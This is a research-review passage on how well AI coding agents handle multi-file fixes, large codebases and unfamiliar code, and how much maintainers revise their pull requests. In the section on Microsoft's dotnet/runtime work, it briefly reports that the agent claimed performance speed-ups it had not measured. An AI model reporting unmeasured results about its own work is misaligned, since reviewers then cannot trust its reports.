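Nashid and colleagues also measured how much the edits within a fix differ from each other, which they call hunk divergence. They had introduced it in an earlier paper, *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (Nashid, Hassan and colleagues, 2025). For every pair of hunks, it combines the difference in their text with their distance in the code, giving a number from 0 to 1. For a fix with n hunks,

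divergence = ln(n) × average difference between pairs

Five identical edits have a divergence of 0, five moderately different ones (an average difference of 0.5) have a divergence of 0.80, and five that differ as much as possible have a divergence of ln(5), or about 1.61. Repeated edits therefore add little to the measure and different edits add more, which makes it the closest thing in these studies to a count of separate decisions. The median divergence was between 0.31 and 0.40 for the bugs that an agent repaired, depending on the agent, and between 0.45 and 0.47 for those it didn't. The difference is in the expected direction, but the two groups overlap a lot. Because distance in the code is part of the measure, it can't fully separate the effect of different edits from the effect of distant ones.

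One of the 12 bugs that no agent repaired, from the Java library Jackson, needs 26 hunks in 16 files, many of them similar edits to error messages. Claude Code changed three of the 16 files. Codex changed four files, two of them wrong, Gemini CLI changed one file in 51 places, and Qwen Code produced no valid patch. Toub's clean-up involved many more files, but he specified the exact text to look for and the rule for changing it. For the Jackson bug, the agents first had to work out from a bug report that the same change belonged in 16 files.

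In another case, from the Closure compiler, the developers' fix changes three files that rely on the same way of storing a name. Claude Code and Codex each changed two of them. Claude Code's patch fixed all 12 failing tests and Codex's fixed 10, but each patch broke two tests that had passed before, because the third file still relied on the old format. The formula's assumption of independence fails here because each edit was reasonable by itself, but together they left the program inconsistent.

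But distance alone doesn't explain the failures, since seven of the 12 bugs need edits in only one file. The number of files the developers changed is also a poor guide to how many a fix needs. Codex changed all of the developers' files for only 75% of the bugs, and Claude Code for only 66%, yet both fixed a far larger share of the bugs. For one bug in a text-encoding library, the developers reorganised three files, while Claude Code added a check for missing values in one, and both fixes pass the tests. Some of these smaller fixes could still be incomplete, because the researchers used only the tests to check whether the patches were correct.

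Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did make that check in *BRIEF* and compared single-hunk with multi-hunk bugs directly. Their tool writes a repair plan from the documentation, the failing tests and the code, has a language model check the plan, and passes it to an existing repair system. They tested it on all 835 bugs in Defects4J and judged correctness by comparing each patch with the developers' fix. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna.

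| Repair system | Single-hunk bugs (463) | Multi-hunk bugs (372) |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent alone | 11.7% | 1.3% |
| RepairAgent with a plan | 43.6% | 14.5% |
| ReinFix alone | 39.7% | 5.1% |
| ReinFix with a plan | 62.2% | 10.5% |

Su and colleagues also report success rates of 39.5% for single-hunk bugs and 13.5% for multi-hunk bugs. These rates are for RepairAgent with a plan, tested only on the 761 bugs in the benchmark for which RepairAgent alone had found no patch that passed the tests.

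These results allow a second test of the formula, with each hunk as one decision. In the multi-hunk part of Defects4J, 177 fixes have two hunks, 78 have three and 117 have four or more. If RepairAgent with a plan gets each hunk right 43.6% of the time, independently, it should repair 11–12% of these bugs, and it repaired 14.5%. The same calculation gives 24–28% for ReinFix, which repaired 10.5%. Hunks are clearly a better unit than lines, which gave predictions wrong by orders of magnitude, but they still aren't reliable, because some hunks repeat each other and others, as in the Closure example, depend on each other.

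The gap between single-hunk and multi-hunk bugs may also be much smaller for general coding agents than for these repair systems. On what are almost certainly the same 372 multi-hunk bugs, Claude Code passed all the tests 93% of the time, while RepairAgent with a plan did so 23% of the time. Higher spending may explain part of this difference, since Claude Code cost about two dollars per bug and RepairAgent with a plan about six cents. Nashid and colleagues didn't run their agents on single-hunk bugs, so we can't tell from these two studies whether the better agents do worse on multi-hunk bugs than on single-hunk ones.

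The ability to search and test also seems to matter a great deal. In the earlier study by Nashid and colleagues, six language models without that ability or any other help repaired none of the most scattered bugs, but Claude Code and Codex later repaired most of them.

### Lines, files or judgements

Of the three candidates, the number of files explains success least well. Agents successfully changed 112 files under two rules, and across GitHub the number of files has little or no association with merging. The number of lines explains success somewhat better. In dotnet/runtime, the success rate falls by 12 points beyond 100 lines, and larger changes run into more conflicts. But the success rate in that table never drops below 64%, even though the number of lines grows a hundredfold or more.

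The number of separate judgements a change requires best fits the results. It explains why a long clean-up can be easier than a short change to a hash function, and why performance work has the lowest success rate in both sets of projects. It also explains why success falls slowly as changes grow, since most of the added lines are tests or follow from decisions somebody has already made.

The weakness of this explanation is that nobody has counted the judgements each task requires. Without a count, it is easy to call a large change mechanical because it succeeded, or to find hidden judgements in a small one because it failed. Microsoft's figures can't rule this out, because the maintainers chose which large tasks to give the agent and probably favoured those that looked mechanical. A fair test would have maintainers list the judgements in each task before an agent starts, then check whether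 the number of judgements predicts the outcome better than the size of the diff.

Even in such a test, some judgements would matter more than others. In the Jackson bug and in Toub's clean-up, the agents' most important mistake was to stop searching too early. Stopping too early can make a change fail even if every edit in it is correct, and deciding when to stop gets harder as there is more code to search.

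## Context limits and large codebases

Microsoft counted 187,393,758 tokens of text in the dotnet/runtime repository. A model with a context window of one million tokens can take in about 0.53% of that at once. The usable share is smaller because the window must also hold the request, tool output and the model's replies.

The leading models of late 2026 usually have context windows of about one million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists that size for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic*, from the model catalogue LLM Reference, gives the same size for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The Gemini 4 models take 1,048,576 tokens, according to AI Toolbox.

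Filling such a window is expensive. OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so a 922,000-token prompt costs about $18, or $1.84 if OpenAI still has the text cached from the previous step. An agent resends the whole conversation at every step, so sixty steps (about the average for a Copilot session) with a full window would cost around $110 even with caching.

Smaller repositories fit better in a model's context window. Microsoft published the same counts for six of the .NET team's other repositories, along with the share of Copilot's pull requests that maintainers merged there over the same ten months.

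| Repository | Tokens (millions) | Share that fits in one million tokens | Pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| dotnet/runtime | 187.4 | 0.5% | 67.9% |
| dotnet/roslyn | 86.0 | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| dotnet/aspnetcore | 49.0 | 2.0% | 71.2% |
| microsoft/aspire | 26.0 | 3.9% | 64.8% |
| dotnet/efcore | 19.0 | 5.3% | 69.2% |
| dotnet/extensions | 5.9 | 17% | 79.7% |
| modelcontextprotocol/csharp-sdk | 0.9 | 100% | 77.3% |

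The two smallest repositories have the highest success rates, and the largest has the second lowest. The rank correlation between size and success is about −0.54, but with only seven repositories, a correlation that strong would occur by chance more than one time in five. The small repositories also differ in other ways. The csharp-sdk project dates from spring 2025, and many of its changes implement a written specification, which settles much of what the code should do.

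Success also varies within dotnet/runtime. Maintainers merged 82.6% of the agent's pull requests for regular expressions and 70.6% of those for the JSON library, although both are in the same 187-million-token repository.

Most changes require reading only a small part of the codebase. The average text file in dotnet/runtime has about 3,300 tokens, so a million-token context window would hold about 300 such files. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the benchmark of 100 hard tasks, the median reference solution changes between four and five files. An agent could read those files, their tests and all the code that calls them and still have most of its window free, but it first has to work out which files to read.

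### How an agent finds what to read

An agent's main tool for this is text search. The search program reads every file from disk and returns only the matching lines, so the context window limits how many results the model can read, not how much code the search covers. For the invoice bug, a search for `Total(` would return the function and its two callers. The agent then opens the files that look relevant, and their text stays in the prompt. When a full window forces a summary, Anthropic also keeps the full history so that the model can look things up again, but this helps only if the model detects that something is missing.

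A search finds only the words the agent thinks to look for. If the shop's program adds up quotes in a function called `sumLines`, a search for "total" misses it, and the same off-by-one error stays in the quotes. Reading through the folder structure instead isn't practical in a very large project. dotnet/runtime has 57,194 files, and if each path takes about 20 tokens, a list of all the paths would fill the context window.

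Agents also search too narrowly, and Toub couldn't say why this happened in the 112-file clean-up. One plausible reason is that searching for a common word returns thousands of lines, and limiting the search to a few folders keeps the output short. On another pull request, a reviewer had to tell the agent to search the whole repository for `collectPerfCounters` because the agent had missed a few uses when renaming. Toub had a language model sort the human comments on merged pull requests, and it classified 121 of them, or 2.4%, as requests to extend the change.

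Summarising can drop a condition that still matters. Suppose the shop owner's request ends with "leave the receipts alone". If the summary an hour later includes only the task of correcting the invoice total, the agent may edit the receipts. Even without a summary, an agent can fail to carry a correction over to other files. In an example from Microsoft, a reviewer objects to `InternalsVisibleTo`, a setting that opens a library's internal code to other code such as tests. The agent might remove the setting from the file under discussion but leave it in the other files it has changed.

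An agent that never opens the right file may also write a second copy of something the project already has, like `priceOfLast` in the invoice program. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study of the Python project crewAI by Huang and colleagues (2026), in which agents often ignored chances to reuse existing code.

### How well models use a full window

A model can accept a million tokens and still make poor use of them. MRCR v2 tests this by asking the model to return a particular one of eight similar passages in a long text. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* reports scores that Anthropic published in early 2026 for a one-million-token input.

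Claude Opus 4.6 returned the right passage 78.3% of the time, compared with 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 25.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 65.1%, up from 18.5% for Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic chose to publish a test that its own new model led, and all these models have successors, but the size of the differences is still informative. Sonnet's score more than tripled in one release, so a 2025 figure is a poor guide to a model from late 2026.

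It is also unclear how far the result applies to coding. An agent that has lost track of a function can search for it again, which MRCR doesn't allow. But large codebases are full of near-identical passages, such as versions of the same method for different platforms, and mixing those up is the mistake that MRCR measures. I expect a model with a low score to make more errors late in a long session, but a retrieval test can't show how many.

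Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, gives Sonnet 5 a context window of one million tokens but summarises the conversation at 500,000. Anthropic doesn't give the reason, which could be accuracy, cost or both.

### What models go by when they pick a file

Researchers usually count bug localisation as successful if the file a model ranks first is one that the reference patch changes. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (Chen, Lao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models choose the file by reading its code or by recognising its name.

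They trained versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, to score files. For each of 300 SWE-bench tasks, a simple word-matching method first picked 100 candidate files. The model then scored each file from the bug report and the file's path (its folders and name), and one version also got up to 50 lines from the top of the file. The researchers then ran the test again with meaningless codes in place of the paths, so that `cirq/value/linear_dict.py` became `d_f4e8/d_a406/m_008e.py`. These are the shares of tasks in which the model ranked a correct file first:

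| What the model saw | Real paths | Meaningless paths |
|---|---|---|
| Path and opening lines | 57.0% | 39.7% |
| Path only | 55.7% | 0.3% |

The 0.3% is unsurprising, because that version gave the model no useful information. The first column matters more. With real paths, adding the opening lines raised the score by barely more than a point, so one can't tell from the usual score whether a model uses the code or sees only file names.

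Chen and colleagues also tested cases where a file's path conflicted with its code. They took tasks where the model had ranked the right file first and swapped that file's path with another file's, leaving the code in place. When the other file was the model's second choice, the model ranked the wrong file first in 77.9% of cases because it now had the right file's path. With a random file, the rate was 63.4%. Shuffling the paths in half of the training examples reduced these rates to 18.6% and 1.1%, so this reliance on paths comes partly from training and can be changed.

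File names are valid evidence because developers name files after what they do. `invoice.go` is a sensible first guess for a wrong invoice total. Names can be misleading or unhelpful in projects where they are out of date or generic, such as those with a `utils` file in every folder. When Chen and colleagues showed the model 862 files under the earliest names in their Git history, it ranked the right file first 3.5 points less often, a much smaller drop than with meaningless paths.

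The first fifty lines of a file are also a poor guide to its contents, because they are often only imports and descriptions. The researchers therefore used 193 of the tasks to test systems that can open whole files. When paths were meaningless, performance collapsed for Agentless, a pipeline that first narrows down files by their paths. GPT-4.1-mini, a small 2025 model with search tools, got much worse, while gpt-6.1-sol, a much newer reasoning model, performed about the same. That last result comes from one configuration, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a strong agent can overcome bad names by reading the files.

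To localise a change, an agent has to find the right function as well as the right file. In a separate experiment, the model often missed the function that needed to change, even when the right file was among its top choices and the function was on its list of candidates. Choosing the right function was strongly associated with passing the tests when a second model could edit only the function it received. The association was uncertain when the second model received the whole file and could choose where to edit, probably because it could correct a bad choice.

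### Repository size and review comments

When an agent misses existing code, a reviewer often points it out. In a project called em, an agent changed one file, and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function". That function already existed in a file the pull request didn't touch. Farrag wrote a program to find comments like this. It picks out names in a review comment, looks them up in the repository as it stood when the contributor started, and checks whether they refer to something outside the change.

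Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories, 6.5% named existing code outside the change. Some of these names could have matched by coincidence, so Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, where 1.1% to 1.4% of the comments matched.

The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in the number of code files (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59). At that ratio, a rate of 6.5% would become about 8.6% in a repository ten times as large. Most of the rise is between small repositories (under about 300 code files) and medium ones (up to 3,000). For larger repositories, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the rise continues, so the study provides little evidence about a repository the size of dotnet/runtime.

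People's pull requests show nearly the same pattern. In the 1,845 repositories with comments on both kinds, the odds rose by a factor of 1.41 for people and 1.40 for agents. Farrag's main comparison, which adjusts for differences between repositories, shows a slightly steeper rise for agents, by a factor of 1.15. Comparing pull requests from the same repository and month reduces that factor to 1.06, which is indistinguishable from no difference. The "human" group consists of every pull request without visible traces of an AI tool, so it may contain some AI-written code.

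Farrag offers two explanations for the rise. Larger projects may have more helpers and conventions for a reviewer to mention, or contributors may see a smaller part of a larger project and miss more of it. If the second explanation were the main one, these pointers should increase more for outsiders than for regular members as projects grow, but the increase was about the same for both. The first explanation therefore seems more likely to me, though Farrag calls the contrast weak.

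The measurement is rough. When Farrag checked 600 comments, about 80% of the references the program found were real, but it found only 44% of all the real ones. It was more accurate on comments on agents' pull requests (82% and 59%), which would put the true share there at about 9%. The check was too small to show whether the program misses more in large repositories or in small ones. Statistically correcting for these errors lowers the factor for agents to 1.22, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.69, so the rise with size could be zero.

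### Two tests in unfamiliar code

ExpertCrowd-SWE and Real-SWE give agents short requests in code they haven't worked on. Vrdoljak and colleagues built ExpertCrowd-SWE for Toptal, a company with a network of freelance engineers. For each of its 100 tasks, an engineer who knows the project wrote a ticket, typically about 150 words long, that describes the desired result but not how to get there. The engineer also solved the task but didn't publish the solution. The tasks come from 87 projects in 11 languages.

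The agent works offline in a copy of the repository, with build tools installed and later versions hidden. For 82 of the tasks, that copy dates from August or September 2026. OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff at the end of April 2026, so the model can't have seen that version of the code in training. The projects are public, so it has probably seen earlier versions, which would make the code more familiar to it than to a new employee.

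The rules for authors allow a task to be hard because it spans several modules, or because the project has unwritten conventions that the agent can discover in the code. They forbid tasks that depend on facts found nowhere in the repository, so a careful enough search should always turn up what the agent needs.

A run's score is normally the weighted share of the criteria it meets. If it fails a must-pass criterion, its score is capped, for example at 60%. If it breaks an absolute condition, such as a ban on changing the project's own tests, it scores zero. With a 60% cap, a run that meets 85% of the criteria by weight but fails a must-pass one would score 60% here and zero on FrontierCode. Each model tried every task five times, with one gap for Gemini.

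| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit every time | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 | 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 | 127 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 | 166 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 | 137 |
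| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 | 160 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 | 73 |

The 67.3% means that Opus 5.5 typically does about two thirds of a job. The 26.6% is closer to the chance that a maintainer could merge the result unchanged, though full credit may be a little stricter because it also requires the optional criteria. Vrdoljak and colleagues picked the final tasks because current models found them hard, so neither number reflects performance on ordinary work. The difference between the top two is too small to be reliable, but they fail in different places, with scores at least 40 points apart on 14 tasks.

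The step counts give some indirect evidence about long sessions. If a filling context window seriously hurt performance, a model's longer runs should score worse, but for every model the correlation between steps and score was close to zero, between −0.15 and 0.17. However, the researchers discarded and repeated runs that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and performance seems most likely to have suffered in those runs.

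Must-pass criteria lowered the score in 7.8% of all runs, and some of these runs broke something that the ticket had said to preserve. GPT-6 Astra lost credit on must-pass criteria in 8.4% of its runs. Its median run had only 33 steps, so it is unlikely to have forgotten the instruction over a long conversation. It more probably overlooked the instruction or gave it too little weight.

Agents do far better on a benchmark with fuller instructions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repairs a benchmark that OpenAI had found to be about 30% broken. Engineers spent 404 hours correcting or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, and a second engineer checked every rewritten instruction by solving the task from the text alone. The best agents resolve up to 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. They can't look up the original fixes online, though the models may remember some from training. Even so, a score this high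 makes it doubtful that working in an existing codebase is the main obstacle. Short tickets that leave agents to discover the requirements in the code seem to be a bigger one.

Real-SWE, from September 2026, uses company code that isn't on the public internet. One of its ten tasks is similar to the invoice bug but harder. A billing service issues every invoice without tax, and the agent must make it charge the right amount. Some businesses set their own tax rate, others need a quote from an outside tax service for each destination, some collect no tax, and certain customers are exempt. The invoice must still go out if the tax service rejects an address. The request includes most of these rules, but the agent must work out where each one belongs in the code. Specific Labs describes Real-SWE's requests as slightly underspecified.

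Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and harness eight times on each task.

| Model and harness | Resolved |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 in Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 in Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 16.2% |

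The top result, from Fable 5.1, is 31 successes in 80 runs, four more than GPT-6 Astra's. If all 80 runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. But the runs cover only ten tasks, and if a model solved each task either every time or never, the margin would be about 30 points. The true margin is somewhere in between, so the order of the top few models means little. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Fable 5.1 finished 17 points behind GPT-6 Astra instead of 5 ahead.

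Both publishers are commercial firms with an interest in showing that their tasks are realistic and hard. Toptal has released 24 of its tasks with their graders, so outsiders can check those. Specific Labs uses licensed company code, which makes its tasks much harder to check. Neither test has a control, such as the same tasks with the relevant files named in the request, so the scores don't separate the difficulty of finding those files from the difficulty of doing the work.

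### Written instructions and a working build

Maintainers can reduce some of this searching by writing down what the agent would otherwise have to discover. Codex reads these notes from `AGENTS.md` in the repository, Claude Code from `CLAUDE.md`, and Copilot from `copilot-instructions.md`. Maintainers can also set up the agent's environment so that it can build the project and run the tests.

Microsoft made both changes to dotnet/runtime at almost the same time, after the agent was at first unable to build the project. The agent struggled with the build on one early pull request, meant to read the Unicode version on iOS (PR 115762), which drew over a hundred comments, many of them hostile, before somebody locked the conversation. The team then opened the firewall to the package servers, wrote an instruction file and added set-up steps.

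The success rate rose from 38.1% to 69% after these changes. The early figure works out at only 8 merged pull requests out of 21, so the underlying rate at that stage could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The monthly numbers give a better idea of the timing: maintainers merged about 62% of the pull requests they decided on from June to October 2025, and about 71% from November 2025 to March 2026. Most of the gain therefore came soon after the set-up changes, and the rest came months later.

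Besides the models and the choice of tasks, the agent itself improved in those months. At first the team had to run a full 20-minute build before every task, because the agent would otherwise run out of time. By January 2026 this was no longer necessary. The instructions also grew in September, October and November, but this didn't reliably improve results, since October 2025 had the lowest rate of any month after May, at 58.8%.

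More controlled evidence gives instruction files only weak support. Farrag summarises two 2026 studies. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the files barely changed how many benchmark tasks agents solved but made the runs more expensive. Arabat and Sayagh found that adding one raised the share of merged pull requests in some projects and lowered it in others. Farrag's own data show no clear sign that an instruction file weakens the link between repository size and comments about existing code, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

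These results are compatible with Microsoft's if most of its early gain came from the working build. Benchmarks normally give the agent an environment where the code already runs, so testing instruction files there measures only what the files add. A good agent can find much of their content by searching, but it can't correct a compile error it never sees. To separate the effects of instruction files and a working build, somebody would have to run the same tasks with and without the build, and I know of no such experiment on a large repository.

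Instructions probably help most with rules that are hard to infer from the code. For example, .NET translates its error messages, so a test that expects the exact English wording can fail on a computer set to Japanese. Agents tend to write such tests. Microsoft added a rule against this, and others like it, to the project's instruction file and says that reviewers then had to delete or rewrite fewer tests, but gives no numbers. Every line also takes up space in the context window, and Anthropic advises keeping project instructions concise.

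The agent had claimed speed-ups without measuring them, so Microsoft's team also taught it to call an existing program that runs benchmarks on dedicated machines. The agent used this program to confirm that its fix to a slow regular expression (PR 125280) improved speed on both Linux and macOS. On another pull request (PR 124320), the measurements were disappointing. When a maintainer asked why, the agent found the flaw in its approach and tried a better one, but the maintainers still closed the pull request.

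Good feedback doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the job. Toub asked it to bring the test coverage of an encryption library (the share of the code that its tests run) as close to 100% as possible (PR 120640). The agent had a tool for measuring coverage, and its first attempt reached 71.8%. Toub asked for much better coverage and got 74.7%, then asked it to keep going until 90% and got 74.9%. Asking it to continue left coverage at 74.9%, and a hint to look at the error-handling code raised it to 75.1%, still 15 points short of the 90% target.

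## How much people edit AI-written code before merging it

Toub made four follow-up requests about test coverage and left the writing to the agent each time. Engineers on the same project often change the agent's code themselves instead, and sometimes they abandon it.

Suppose the agent's invoice fix works but adds a helper, `priceOfLast`, that duplicates one already in the project. The maintainer could leave a comment, and the agent would switch to the existing helper. The maintainer could also make that change directly, which adds a human commit to the pull request, or close the pull request and fix the loop from scratch.

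GitHub records every comment and commit, so researchers can count them. Rewrites are much harder to count because the replacement looks like any other human change and may not mention the agent's attempt.

### Comments and commits in dotnet/runtime

The most detailed counts come from dotnet/runtime, where maintainers chose every task they gave Copilot. Of the 535 agent pull requests they merged, 280 (52.3%) contained human commits. To see when the work happened, Microsoft split each pull request's commits at the first human comment. Before that comment, Copilot had typically made two commits, one of them an empty commit that it always creates when it starts. The agent therefore usually made one real attempt and then waited. This is what followed in the 529 merged pull requests with a complete history:

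| Commits after the first human comment | Merged pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 158 | 29.9% |
| 1–3 | 177 | 33.5% |
| 4–10 | 150 | 28.4% |
| 11 or more | 44 | 8.3% |

Of the 158 pull requests, 62 received no human comments, and nearly all of those were simple changes. In the rest of the table, the agent made 1,332 of the later commits and people made 838, or 39%.

Together, the counts show that people edited just over half of the merged changes, and about 30% were merged without revision. In the remaining sixth or so, the agent made all the revisions in response to comments. The split is approximate because a person can push a commit before anyone comments.

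These counts also don't measure how much code people changed, because a corrected typo and a rewritten function each count as one commit. Toub writes that the human commits were often specific tweaks that took less time to make than to explain.

Of the 3,585 merged pull requests that people wrote, 368 (10.3%) contained commits from someone other than the author. The fivefold difference exaggerates how much more correction the agent needs, because the count excludes revisions people make to their own pull requests after a review but includes edits by an engineer who requested the change from Copilot. A fairer comparison would leave out commits by the engineer who made the request.

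Agent pull requests also drew more comments. The median merged agent pull request had 10, compared with 7 for people's, and 24.5% had more than 20, compared with 15.5%. These totals include automated messages and the agent's own replies. People wrote 5,083 of the comments on the agent's merged pull requests, or about 9.5 of the average 16.5 per pull request, so the agent's replies may explain part of the gap. But people keep the hardest work for themselves, which should draw more discussion, so the gap might be wider if the tasks were equally hard.

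Toub had a language model sort those 5,083 comments, and it classified 45.3% as requests for a specific change to the code. One reviewer wrote, "This should call the ThrowHelper method instead of manually throwing the exception", the same kind of complaint as the one about `priceOfLast`. Another 4.6% concerned failing builds or tests, about 2% concerned style, and 1.9% asked for more tests. Only 1.8% questioned the overall approach.

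Microsoft takes this as a sign that the agent generally understood its tasks and needed steering more than correction. But the sample includes only merged pull requests, which makes that conclusion look stronger than it is. Pull requests with a bad approach were more likely to be closed, and the model put 41 of the 253 closed ones in that category.

Two maintainers, Toub and a colleague, wrote 36% of the human comments on Copilot's pull requests, and the ten most active reviewers wrote 61%. The figures therefore partly reflect the habits of a small group.

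In the same team's csharp-sdk project, people added commits to 32.6% of Copilot's pull requests, compared with 45.1% in dotnet/runtime (both figures include unmerged pull requests). Reviewers left 0.37 comments per 100 changed lines, about a tenth of the 3.73 in dotnet/runtime. Some of the same engineers work on both projects, so stricter reviewers probably explain little of the difference. The csharp-sdk project is smaller and new, and has few old conventions for the agent to miss.

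### Changes that people abandoned or replaced

Some pull requests took a lot of work before maintainers closed them. In one (PR 115826), the agent tried to let programs explicitly shut down `HttpClientFactory`, a component that manages web connections. The pull request went through 55 commits and 81 review comments before the maintainers decided they didn't want the feature. In another (PR 122749), the agent wrote hundreds of lines for a new way of searching text, and measurements then showed that it wasn't worth adding.

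Both count as failures in the success rate, though the maintainers learned something from each. The first probably took more human effort than most merges do.

Of the agent's 253 closed pull requests, 32 were replaced by another pull request, which is where a maintainer's own rewrite would normally appear. Complete rewrites therefore seem much rarer than direct edits, which occurred in 396 pull requests. Engineers may also have abandoned some of the 112 drafts that expired without review and written the changes by hand.

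Maintainers seldom reverted merged changes. They reverted 0.6% of the agent's, but that is only three reverts, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.6%. The rate for all other changes, including those by automated tools, was 0.8%, which is within that range. Microsoft found reverts by searching pull request titles, so it may have missed some.

A low revert rate is also weak evidence about the agent's own work, because people had already corrected half of these changes before merging them. It better reflects the combined work of agent and reviewer.

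### Why edited pull requests merge more often

Among the agent pull requests they had decided on, maintainers merged 86.2% of those with human commits and 55.1% of those without. Maintainers choose which pull requests to edit and have little reason to edit one they don't want, so this difference doesn't show that a little human editing saves many changes from rejection.

For example, suppose an agent opens 100 pull requests and the maintainers want 60 of them. They merge all 60, editing 30 of them first, and close the other 40 without editing them. All of the edited pull requests are merged, but only 30 of the 70 unedited ones are, or 43%. The gap is 57 points, even though editing had no effect on which pull requests were merged.

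A similar effect must explain part of the gap in dotnet/runtime. Nobody reviewed the 112 expired drafts, so few of them can have received human commits. If none did, leaving them out raises the success rate of unedited pull requests from 55.1% to 72.6% and narrows the gap from 31 points to about 14. Engineers also closed experiments they had never firmly meant to merge.

Maintainers surely got some changes merged only by editing them, such as those where the agent couldn't test its code on Windows. The number is unknown because nobody can see what would have happened if the maintainer had left another comment instead. Measuring the effect would require an experiment that randomly selects which pull requests maintainers may edit.

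In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 agent pull requests from many projects in the AIDev collection. They used the "Co-Authored-By" line, which names a second author in a commit message, as a sign of collaboration. Pull requests with this line were merged 53.8% of the time, compared with 79.8% for those without it, so human involvement seemed to make merging less likely.

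The reason was the mix of agents. Codex supplied 65% of the pull requests, had a high merge rate and almost never added the line. Copilot and Devin nearly always added it and had much lower merge rates. Among Copilot's pull requests the association reversed, and 47.4% of those with the line were merged, compared with 6.2% of those without it. The association also reversed among Devin's, with a gap of 33.5 percentage points.

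These gaps mostly disappeared under closer comparison. For Devin, comparing pull requests within the same repository cut the gap to 1.6 points. For Copilot, more than half of the pull requests without the line were drafts that Copilot had marked as work in progress, many with a single commit. When the researchers compared only Copilot pull requests with several commits, within the same repository, the gap was 4.8 points and could easily have been chance. But that comparison included only 38 pull requests without the line, so it could have missed a true effect of 20 points.

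Merging was more consistently associated with another sign of human involvement, a person's name on the commits. Pull requests merged 82.0% of the time when the commits listed a person as both author and committer, compared with 47.6% when they listed a bot as both. The difference remained among pull requests from the same agent and among those with similar numbers of commits. But a developer who commits an agent's work under their own name has probably already decided to keep it, which may explain some of the difference.

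### Claude Code's pull requests against people's

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 projects between February and April 2025. They matched these with 567 that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without Claude Code. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others.

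The 92 rejections give little information about code quality. Nobody left an explanation for 59 of them. About 11 others were rejected in favor of a different solution, and only four had a clear technical fault, such as a poor design or a new bug.

Of the merged Claude Code pull requests, 54.9% consisted of a single commit, which Watanabe and colleagues count as merged without revision. The share for the developers' other pull requests was 58.5%, and the difference could be due to chance. Revised pull requests had a median of two further commits in both groups. The revisions were often large, with later commits in the median revised Claude Code pull request changing 94% as many lines as the original submission, compared with 121% in the developers' other pull requests.

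The researchers then read the changes made to the 214 revised Claude Code pull requests and sorted them by purpose. A pull request could fall into several groups.

| Purpose of the revision | Share of revised pull requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 47.7% | Stopping the program when a file operation fails, where the agent only printed a warning |
| Documentation | 29.0% | Deleting installation instructions that the change had made outdated |
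| Restructuring | 27.1% | Moving start-up code that the agent had repeated in several places into one module |
| Style | 23.4% | Removing unused imports |
| Housekeeping | 21.0% | Raising the version number for a release |
| Tests | 16.4% | Testing how the program detects a graphics card |
| New features | 15.4% | Letting a review comment cover several lines |

The two people who sorted the revisions initially agreed on only 64% of the labels, so the percentages are rough. Still, nearly half of the revised pull requests needed at least one bug fix before they were merged. The repeated start-up code is a larger version of the `priceOfLast` problem.

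Claude was named as a co-author on 34.1% of the revision commits, and 41.1% of the revised pull requests had at least one such commit. Developers can turn off the co-author label, so Claude may have helped with more of the revisions than these figures show.

Claude Code's 54.9% is much higher than the 29.9% for Copilot's coding agent in dotnet/runtime, but the two figures measure different things. Claude Code usually runs on a developer's own computer, so the developer can correct the code before submitting it. The developer can also fold a correction into the original commit, so researchers see only one commit. Copilot's coding agent puts its first attempt directly into a pull request, where every later correction is visible. The models also differ, and coding agents have changed a lot since early 2025.

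### Merge rates for other agents

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026), Popescu, Gros and colleagues studied 111,969 pull requests from June to August 2025, about 21,000 of them by people. Pull requests from Claude Code and Codex were merged more often than people's, while those from Copilot and Devin were merged less often.

These rankings depend heavily on which repositories the agents work in. About 75% of the pull requests from Codex and from Google's agent Jules went to repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of people's pull requests. Many of these repositories are personal projects, where the developer who asked for the change also decides whether to merge it and may already have read the code in a chat window. Among the most popular third of projects, Copilot's merge rate was about 27 percentage points below people's.

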